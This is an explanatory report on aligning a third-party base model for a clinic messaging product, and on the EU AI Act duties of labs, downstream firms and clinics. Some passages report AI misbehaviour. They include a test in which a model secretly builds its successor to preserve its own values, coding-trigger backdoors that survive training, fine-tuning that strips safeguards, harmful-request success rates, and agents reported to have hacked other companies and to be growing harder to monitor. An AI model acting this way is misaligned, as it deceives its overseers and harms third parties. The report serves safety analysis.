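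### The case that a thousand examples will do

*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023), by Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta and several universities, makes the classic argument that alignment takes little data. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest by hand. Human raters judged the answers of the resulting model, LIMA, to be as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the strongest model, 43% of the time.

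Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a firm with a good base model has little left to do to align it. The argument may be even stronger today, since recent pretraining data already contains many chatbot conversations.

The safety results were much weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples concerned safety. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with clearly malicious intent. A thousand examples would probably give the clinic firm's model the right tone within a week or two, which is a risk because the product would look finished in customer demonstrations long before it was safe.

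### The case that the base pulls back

If alignment changes only a model's style, it may also be easy to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are "elastic", meaning that a little further training after alignment moves them back towards what they learned in pretraining.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and suppose a small third dataset then disturbs the model. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the resulting losses of fit to the first two datasets, the theorem implies

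Δ₂ / Δ₁ ~ |D₁| / |D₂|

where |D| is the size of a dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the weaker spring stretches further.

The ratio for the clinic firm is again 150,000, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect, because the theorem gives only how the effect scales. The theorem also assumes that the data has a particular statistical shape and that the model learned all three datasets together, whereas a real firm trains on one after another.

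The experiments are more modest than the theorem. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved copies at three points during training. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, but the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229.

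In the other, they trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. One version of the task used safe and unsafe replies, and the other used positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more good examples performed better at first, but their performance fell faster and ended up worse. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

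That last result is worrying for a firm whose base model is far larger than any of these. But the bad examples were the exact opposite of the good ones, and no well-meaning firm trains on data like that. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the same theory and suggests where ordinary data might do similar damage. It identifies the riskiest examples as those whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would predict. A firm can measure that difference before training and review those examples closely.

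None of this favours the lab over the firm, because a lab's own alignment data is also tiny next to its pretraining data, so the same pull acts on the lab's work. But the theory does undermine the assumption that a base model will stay aligned if the firm aligns it once and then keeps updating it with new clinic messages.

### Putting alignment into pretraining

If a fine-tuned model tends to revert to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, the obvious remedy is to change the pretraining. Only the upstream provider can do that from the start, so an experiment showing that it is necessary would be a strong argument for leaving alignment to that provider.

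Tice and colleagues ran the closest thing to such an experiment. They suspected that models learn how an AI should behave partly from the many stories and articles in which one behaves badly. So they pretrained several models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. These included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. For another, they added documents in which the AI acts badly, and for a third they filtered out most discussion of AI.

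The test gave each model a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the official specification or secretly make it preserve the model's own values. On questions whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic documents, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering lowered this to 31%, the bad documents raised it to 51%, and the good documents lowered it to 9%. On questions with no matching documents, the good documents still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to the test.

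All the models then went through the same alignment training, with the more than two million conversations and the preference pairs described above. This training did not close the gap between them. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good documents.

Two details weaken this result as evidence that some of the work belongs upstream. Tice and colleagues point out that their alignment data dealt mostly with misuse and toxic language, while the test dealt with deception and power-seeking, so a firm that wrote conversations about those subjects might have closed much of the gap. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good documents only at the end, in an extra billion tokens of training on a finished base model. After alignment training, that model chose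 the bad action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the one that had seen good documents throughout.

A downstream firm that has the weights of a raw base model can train it on those extra billion tokens itself. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the training would take about 370 chip-hours, or $1,100 at the price assumed above, plus the cost of generating half a billion tokens of documents. An Amazon customer who starts from an early Nova checkpoint could try something similar.

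The method also lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the late version scored 0.47 instead of 0.53. The good documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, and a small model's multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of how a product would behave.

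Some alignment work does seem to require the lab that trains the base model. Earlier research that Tice and colleagues cite found that strict filtering before pretraining can leave a model with very little knowledge of a chosen technical subject. A lab could use such filtering to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. If it doesn't, a downstream firm receives a model that already has the knowledge and can only train the model not to reveal it.

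### Starting from a raw base or an aligned model

Many makers publish a raw and an aligned version of the same model, so a firm can often choose which to adapt. Sivapiran and Uddin compared the two starting points for five models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both versions the same way, with supervised fine-tuning followed by one of two kinds of preference training. They tested only code generation, measuring whether the programs worked and how well they were written. They did not test how the models handled harmful requests.

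The raw versions improved far more in percentage terms. On tests of whether their code worked, they gained 28.8% on average, against 4.9% for the versions that the makers had already fine-tuned. But they usually started so far behind that they didn't catch up. Llama-3-8B solved 37% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test, and preference training raised this to 53%. The same training lowered the score of the maker's fine-tuned version from 61% to 56%, which was still higher than the raw version's.

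The percentage gains in code quality are close to meaningless. The largest, 75%, came from CodeLlama-7b's score rising from 0.48 to 0.84 out of ten. The raw Llama-3-8B scored 0.03 both before and after preference training, which suggests that its answers were mostly unusable, while its fine-tuned counterpart rose from 5.42 to 6.53.

One exception was MBPP, a set of simpler programming problems, where the raw Llama-3-8B finished at 69%, above the fine-tuned version's starting score of 65%. The fine-tuned versions were also more likely to get much worse, as CodeLlama's did on quality. Still, a firm that wants the best product would usually do better to start from the maker's aligned version. This is probably because the makers' fine-tuning was much larger and broader than what Sivapiran and Uddin added, so a firm with enough data and patience might close the gap.

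### Two firms that retrained DeepSeek's R1

Few public accounts describe a company aligning someone else's raw base model. The best-documented field cases concern R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek released as open weights in January 2025. DeepSeek had already put R1 through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning, according to *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), so it was not a raw base. It could hold a conversation and declined some harmful requests. It also refused questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, or answered them with the official line. Two American companies wanted to change how it handled those questions, so these cases show a firm replacing part of another company's alignment.

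Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released its version of DeepSeek-R1 on 18 February 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. Human experts listed about 300 censored topics, and a classifier picked out 40,000 prompts that touched on them. Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to those prompts, with the reasoning written out in R1's usual style. The company found good answers hard to obtain and has not disclosed its exact sources, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

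Perplexity tested its adapted version of R1 on more than 1,000 prompts, using human and AI judges. R1 had censored around 85% of the sensitive questions, and the new model censored none. Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card also reports that the new model did no worse than R1 at mathematics and reasoning.

Microsoft followed in April 2025 with a broader retraining, described in *MAI-DS-R1*. It used about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where people had reported bias and 110,000 safety examples from a public dataset. R1 itself generated the answers to both sets. Microsoft then compared all three models on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages and 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test.

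| Microsoft's tests | DeepSeek's R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked-topic prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| How well the answers met the question (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Of these, cybercrime requests | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| Mathematics problems in Chinese solved | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

Both firms achieved their aim on blocked topics. Perplexity's published method included no safety training, and its model was about as willing as R1 to help with harmful requests. The rise from 44.1% to 48.1% amounts to about 13 requests out of 320 and may be due to chance. The drop in Chinese mathematics is larger, and it did not show up in Perplexity's own tests. Microsoft was testing a rival's model against its own.

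Outside research also raised doubts about R1 1776's accuracy. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that the model refused none of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. But when two AI judges compared its answers to 600 of them with answers obtained from the original R1, one judge preferred the original's accuracy in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Training had made the model answer but couldn't guarantee that the answers were true, which matters for a clinic firm because a confident wrong answer about a drug is worse than a refusal.

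MAI-DS-R1 is the more useful guide to what it takes to make a model safe. Microsoft started with a model that already had some alignment and trained it on 110,000 safety examples. This cut the success rate of harmful requests by more than half, but a fifth still succeeded. Microsoft advises anyone who uses the model to add content filters and continuous monitoring, and lists medical advice as outside the model's intended uses. On Microsoft's platform, classifiers check prompts and replies by default. A general filter like this probably wouldn't stop a reply saying that ibuprofen is fine, because the wording doesn't look harmful.

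### Faults that come with the base

A downstream firm can only correct the faults it finds, and some of them can stay hidden through the firm's own training.

Three companies trained the 70-billion-parameter model, a smaller version of Perplexity's R1 1776. Meta trained the original Llama, DeepSeek fine-tuned it for reasoning, and Perplexity retrained it to answer censored questions. Rager and colleagues searched for topics that it still refused. At full precision, it answered questions about Tiananmen Square and other sensitive subjects. When they stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, a routine way to save memory, it refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version would discuss. Perplexity's retraining had evidently suppressed some effects of DeepSeek's training without removing them from the weights. Perplexity had tested the full-precision version but was serving customers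 the 8-bit one. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Other faults appear only with a particular kind of prompt. The coding trigger that Dubiński and colleagues found came from earlier fine-tuning, and it survived later training on either harmless conversations or Alpaca's everyday instructions. Tice and colleagues provide some evidence that pretraining can also leave such a fault. When they added the documents about badly behaved AI late in the base model's training, the harm lasted through alignment training. But when they spread such documents over all of pretraining, the aligned model was slightly better than the ordinary one, so bad text in a corpus doesn't always make the final model worse.

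A buyer would find such faults hard to detect by testing. If a fraction q of patients' messages trigger a fault, the chance that none of n randomly chosen test messages triggers it is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1/10,000 and the 3,000 tests budgeted above, that chance is 74%. In a service that handles 50,000 messages a day, the fault would occur about five times a day.

Testing the base model before buying it is of limited help. A raw model may continue a patient's question instead of answering it, and a fault in its advice may become visible only after the firm has trained it to give advice. By then the firm can't easily tell whether its own data caused the fault. Rager and colleagues could list what a model refused, but they could not tell whether its maker had intended each refusal or whether it had emerged by accident. Finding out requires the training data, which makers rarely share, whatever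 other documents the law entitles a buyer to.

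## What the EU AI Act asks of each firm in the chain

A firm can't find every fault in a model by testing it, so it depends partly on what the lab discloses. The EU AI Act requires many labs to give certain documents to the firms that build on their models, but it does not forbid labs from selling an unaligned base model. For most models, the maker has to do little else beyond providing some documents and respecting copyright. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate large-scale risks, which is hard to do without aligning the model or keeping tight control of it.

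The Act leaves most of the work of making a product safe to the company that sells it, but the rules that would enforce this don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Model provider, system provider, deployer

A company's duties depend on its role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. An AI system is the working product, which takes input such as a patient's message and produces a reply.

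In the clinic example, the lab is the provider of a model and the clinic firm is the provider of a system built on that model. A clinic that uses the software is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its professional activity. One company can be both provider and deployer, as a hospital would be if it built its own messaging tool.

Companies outside the EU have these duties too. A Californian lab that offers its model in the EU is a provider there, and a software firm whose product answers patients in Lyon is covered by the Act even if it runs the product from Boston. How a lab supplies its model makes little difference, because the European Commission counts downloads, cloud services and access through a programming interface as ways of placing a model on the market.

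A raw base model almost certainly counts as a general-purpose model. The Commission's working test is whether the model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images from text, or video from text. The 70-billion-parameter model in the clinic example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 63 times that threshold. The test allows exceptions for unusually narrow or unusually general models, but it does not depend on whether anyone has trained the model to refuse requests.

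### What the lab owes for an ordinary model

Article 53 sets out the lab's main duties (the current text is in the European Commission's *Article 53*). The lab must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and show it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must prepare separate documents for firms that want to build the model into their own systems. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Under Article 54, a lab outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

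Nothing in this list requires the lab to align the model. Article 53 requires the lab to record its test results but sets no minimum result. A lab could meet this duty by truthfully recording that its model explains how to poison someone whenever a user asks.

The documents for downstream firms must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum contents. According to the Commission's summary, these include the tasks the model is meant for, the uses the lab permits, the model's architecture and size, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of the training data.

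Test results appear in the file for the authorities but not in that minimum list. If the clinic firm asks how often the model gives dangerous advice about drugs, the lab may be able to withhold the figure, especially as the Act also protects trade secrets. The firm could reply that nobody has a good understanding of a model's limitations without knowing how it did on safety tests, which is a reasonable reading of the text. For a raw base model, the lab could probably satisfy the duty by stating plainly that the model has had no safety training and won't reliably refuse harmful requests. That warning is useful to a buyer and takes the lab almost no effort.

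The public training summary won't help much in tracing hidden faults, because it can't replace the data itself. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many labs had published only cursory information about their training data, or none.

### What the open-source exemption removes

A lab that releases its model under a free and open-source licence has even fewer duties. It doesn't have to write documentation for the authorities or for downstream firms, and if it is outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

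The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and the lab publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission adds that a lab that monetises the model does not qualify. A lab that publishes its weights but restricts how firms may use them must still provide the documents.

The Commission justifies the exemption by arguing that open models are already transparent, which is partly true. A firm with the weights can run any test it likes, and no document from the lab could replace that. But the firm can't learn from the weights what was in the training data or which faults the lab noticed and didn't fix. A firm that downloads a raw base model has more alignment work to do than any other downstream firm, yet under the exemption it may have the least right to information about the model.

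The exemption covers the model but not the firm's product. A separate exemption for open-source AI systems doesn't cover high-risk systems or systems with transparency duties. A program that chats with patients has such duties, so they would still apply if the clinic firm released its software as open source.

### When the lab must also reduce risk

The Act has a stricter regime for general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are models with capabilities at the level of the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The model in the clinic example is at 63% of that threshold. If the lab had trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would have crossed the line:

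6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (24 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Alignment training barely changes this number. It uses so little compute that a base model and its aligned version nearly always fall on the same side of the threshold.

A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for the same duties, using criteria such as its test results, number of users and access to tools, according to another European Commission page.

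Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four more duties for the provider of a model in this class. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. It must also protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattack. The open-source exemption does not apply to models in this class.

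Even here, the Act does not expressly ban selling an unaligned base model. It requires the lab to mitigate the risks, and alignment is one way to do that. A lab could instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, or keep the raw model on its own servers, choose its customers carefully and filter the model's output. A lab that published the weights of a raw base model in this class would probably find it much harder to comply, because nearly all the mitigation would have to be in the weights already.

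The duty also covers only certain risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these as large-scale harms, such as chemical or biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A wrong answer about ibuprofen is not on that scale, so a lab could comply fully with Article 55 and still supply a model that gives poor advice to people on blood thinners.

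### What the Code of Practice expects

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail labs need is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Labs can show compliance by following it or by persuading the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

The Code's most important passage on later modification by others is about safety mitigations. It calls for the makers of systemic-risk models to use measures that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how they release the model. The measures it suggests include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and releasing the model in stages.

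This is a demanding standard. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten examples, and a lab whose model failed as easily today could hardly call its mitigations robust. However, the Code addresses people who fine-tune a model in order to break its safeguards. The clinic firm doesn't intend to do that, and the harm it is likely to cause, such as making the model warn about bleeding less often, isn't a systemic risk. The Code also recommends that labs make it easy for firms that modify their models to report serious incidents, which is the closest it comes to a regular exchange between labs and those firms.

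Commitment 8 of the Code requires the lab to allocate responsibility for risk within its own organization, but gives no duties to customers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the four jobs the commitment covers: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The lab has to decide who does each job and give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. This should make it harder for a lab to neglect its own duties.

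### What the firm that sells the product owes

The clinic firm already has transparency duties under Article 50. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with an AI, and AI-generated text has had to carry a mark that software can detect. Companies whose products were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A patient should therefore know that no clinician wrote the reply about ibuprofen, though the reply can still be wrong.

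The duties about the content of the reply apply only to high-risk AI systems. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the opening of Article 16, under which the provider must ensure that its system meets the Act's technical requirements. Those requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, include managing risks throughout the system's life, checking that the training data is suitable, keeping records, writing instructions for deployers, designing the system so that people can supervise it, and reaching an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the requirements before it goes on sale.

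These requirements apply to the whole system, including behaviour inherited from the base model. If the lab's model already understated the danger of mixing warfarin with ibuprofen, the clinic firm still has to find and address that fault, which is why the lab's documents matter so much to the firm. For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply.

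Whether the clinic firm's product is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. A product can be high-risk under either Annex III or Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients, so a product that decides whose message needs an urgent reply might qualify. Annex I covers products that already have their own EU safety laws. Software meant to inform treatment usually counts as a medical device, and most such devices need approval from an outside body, which makes them high-risk under the AI Act as well.

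A product that only books appointments would probably fall outside both routes, but one that tells patients which painkillers they can take probably wouldn't. The firm can't settle the matter by calling its product "administrative" in the manual if its advertising promises medical answers. Firms have little official help with cases in between, since the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft at the end of July 2026.

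The amended Act also allows the Commission to limit some of these duties for products already covered by safety laws that protect people at least as well as the Act does. These products could include medical software. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which products and duties this covers.

### What the clinic owes

The clinic's duties also depend on whether the product is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign supervision to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the clinic controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. For a messaging tool, that could mean keeping the medication lists it feeds to the model up to date. The clinic must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell its staff before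 using the system.

For patients, a clinic's most important duty is to monitor the product. If the clinic has reason to think the product may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it and inform the firm and the national authority. If it finds a serious incident, it must tell the firm immediately and then the authority. Serious incidents under the Act include serious harm to a person's health, which would probably cover a bleed that puts someone in hospital.

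Some deployers, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, will also have to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty starts on 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027.

None of this requires a clinic to understand how the model was trained. A clinic that carefully follows bad instructions has largely met its obligations, and the firm that wrote the instructions is responsible.

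### The patient's message, duty by duty

The table lists the duties in the clinic example, assuming the clinic firm has not changed the model enough to become a model provider itself.

| Company | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Documents for the authorities and the clinic firm (Article 53), unless the model is free and open-source | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
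| Lab | Copyright policy and public training summary (Article 53) | Same dates |
| Lab, if the model has systemic risk | Evaluate the model, mitigate large-scale risks, report serious incidents, secure the model (Article 55) | Same dates |
| Clinic firm | Tell patients they are dealing with an AI and mark its text (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by older products |
| Clinic firm, if the product is high-risk | Manage risks, check data, ensure accuracy, write instructions, allow for human supervision (Articles 9 to 16) | 2 December 2027 under Annex III, 2 August 2028 under Annex I |
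| Clinic, if the product is high-risk | Follow instructions, supervise, monitor, keep logs, report incidents (Article 26) | Same dates as for the clinic firm |

Suppose the patient on warfarin is hospitalized this month, December 2026. Suppose also that the lab sent the clinic firm accurate documents about a model below the systemic-risk threshold, and that the product told the patient it was an AI and put the required mark on its text. In that case, it is quite possible that nobody broke the AI Act. The lab had no duty to make the model good at answering questions about drugs. The clinic firm will have that duty only once the high-risk rules apply, and Article 26 does not yet require the clinic to report what happened.

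If the same thing happens in September 2028 and the product is a high-risk medical device, the clinic must report the bleed. The authority can then ask the firm how it tested advice about blood thinners, whether it looked for old replies that depended on a patient's chart, and how a clinician was supposed to catch a mistake. As before, the lab owes little beyond the documents unless its model has systemic risk.

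The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them but didn't change the dates for general-purpose models. So for at least another year, and another 20 months for medical products, the Act has enforceable rules for the company at the top of the chain but only transparency duties for the firm whose product patients use. During that time, if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act doesn't require any company in the chain to make sure the advice is safe. Other laws still apply, including those on medical devices and data protection, but medical-device law wasn't written for fine-tuned language models. Patients may be able to claim compensation, but only after they are injured.

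The later deadline for older models leaves a smaller gap in the duties of the labs that train the original models. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, so its maker doesn't have to comply until August 2027, while the makers of Apertus, which came out in September 2025, had to comply at once.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Different authorities supervise the lab and the clinic firm. The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. It also supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, such as a lab's own chatbot, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise other companies' systems, including the clinic firm's. After a bad reply, a national authority would examine the product, while the AI Office would hold the powers over the lab.

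The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with turnover above €500 million.

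The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Commission's AI Office has few people for close technical work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

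The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how labs prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

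Virkkunen's list didn't include what happens to a model's safeguards when customers fine-tune it, though a question about monitoring use could lead to that issue. Since then, the Office has focused on labs' own agents. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and noted that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. In November the Commission asked both labs for more details, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

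In an open letter that month, three civil-society groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. Uuk reports that the groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. The complaint matters for downstream firms too, because the compute figure a lab reports largely determines whether the lab has to mitigate risk at all.

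National enforcement is further behind. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single contact point, but reportedly only eight had done so by March 2026. The clinic firm may not yet know which office would supervise it.

### How a downstream firm can report a lab

Article 89(2) gives a downstream firm the right to complain to the AI Office about the provider of the model it builds on, and the European Commission published a form for this on 31 July 2026. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists the grounds, which are breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A firm can report missing or inadequate documents, a missing copyright policy or training summary, or, for a systemic-risk model, failures in testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting or security.

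To complain to the Commission about a lab, the firm has to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and name a contact at the lab. It must also describe the facts and say which provision it thinks the lab has broken, according to the article's text on ai-act-law.eu. It can write in any official EU language. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but the firm can't make one anonymously. That may put off a firm whose product runs on the lab's servers, particularly if so few customers have the same problem that the lab could guess who complained.

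Clinics can't use this channel because they don't provide a system. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to everyone but covers only systems that the AI Office supervises. The clinic firm's product isn't one of them, so a clinic or patient would have to complain about it to the national authority.

The complaint channel's value to the clinic firm depends on which model it chose. If the firm pays for a closed model and the lab's documents describe safety training that never took place, it has a strong complaint under Article 53. If it downloads a free, open-source base model below the systemic-risk threshold, it can complain only about the copyright policy and the training summary. It cannot complain in either case merely because an ordinary model arrived unaligned.

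## When a firm that fine-tunes takes on the provider's duties

So far the clinic firm has been the provider of a system, and the lab has been the provider of the model inside it. If the firm changes the model enough, it becomes a model provider too and takes on some of the lab's duties. The firm can also become a model provider without fine-tuning if the lab has kept its model out of the EU. Under separate rules in Article 25, a hospital that buys a high-risk product can become that product's provider.

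Under the European Commission's reading of the Act, almost no firm that fine-tunes a model today changes it enough to become its provider. The Commission looks mainly at how much compute the firm used. This test is easy to apply, but compute is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed.

### The one-third rule

Under the Act's recitals, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the firm that fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provided an answer two weeks before the duties for models took effect.

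The guidelines call a firm that changes someone else's general-purpose model a downstream modifier. The European Commission (2025) treats such a firm as the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Those are hard to measure, so the Commission added a numerical indicator. If C is the compute that went into training the original model and ΔC is the compute that went into the modification, the firm becomes a provider when

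ΔC > C / 3

Sometimes the firm can't be expected to know C, perhaps because the lab never disclosed it, and can't estimate it either. A fixed number then replaces C / 3:

- If the original model has systemic risk: a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- For any other general-purpose model: a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP

These fallback values create an odd jump at 10²⁵ FLOP. If two labs keep their training compute secret, and one model took slightly less than that to train and the other slightly more, a firm could use a hundred times as much compute to fine-tune the second before it counted as a provider. The fallback is also nearly always lower than the real threshold, because it is based on the smallest model in each class. A firm near the threshold should therefore get the lab's training compute figure in writing.

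A firm that takes on the provider's duties has to document only its own modification, and its copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The firm must then also notify the Commission and carry out the Article 55 duties. The Commission argues that the original lab can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect the risk.

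The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, although the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission is also not quite consistent about how firm the one-third threshold is. In the guidelines, it describes the threshold as "an indicative criterion" for a significant change, which leaves room for exceptions. In its FAQ, it tells firms that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the threshold.

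The rule applies only to downstream firms. The Commission's draft used the same fraction to decide when a lab's own new version counts as a new model. In the final text, anything the original lab does to its model after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. A customer could therefore become a provider by carrying out a training run that would not change anyone's status if the lab did it.

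It matters who modifies the model, but this isn't obvious in hosted fine-tuning. The Commission would decide case by case, and it says control over the weights may be an important factor. A firm that only uploads files could argue that it hasn't modified the model.

The Commission also dropped a second trigger from the final rules for modifiers. Under the draft, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a modifier could take on the systemic-risk duties if it knew, or should have known, that the original training and its own modification together used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If a firm added 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the draft would have covered the firm. Under the final rules, the firm would have used only half the compute needed to meet the one-third threshold. Hacker and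 Holweg had supported the trigger because it would stop companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting a model's development among themselves.

### What the rule means for the clinic firm

The figures for the clinic example compare with the threshold as follows:

- The lab's training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- The threshold: 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- The firm's fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

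The fine-tuning is 50,000 times too small for the firm to take on the provider's duties. If the lab had kept its compute secret, the firm would have had to use the fallback value of 3.3 × 10²², and the fine-tuning would still be about 800 times too small.

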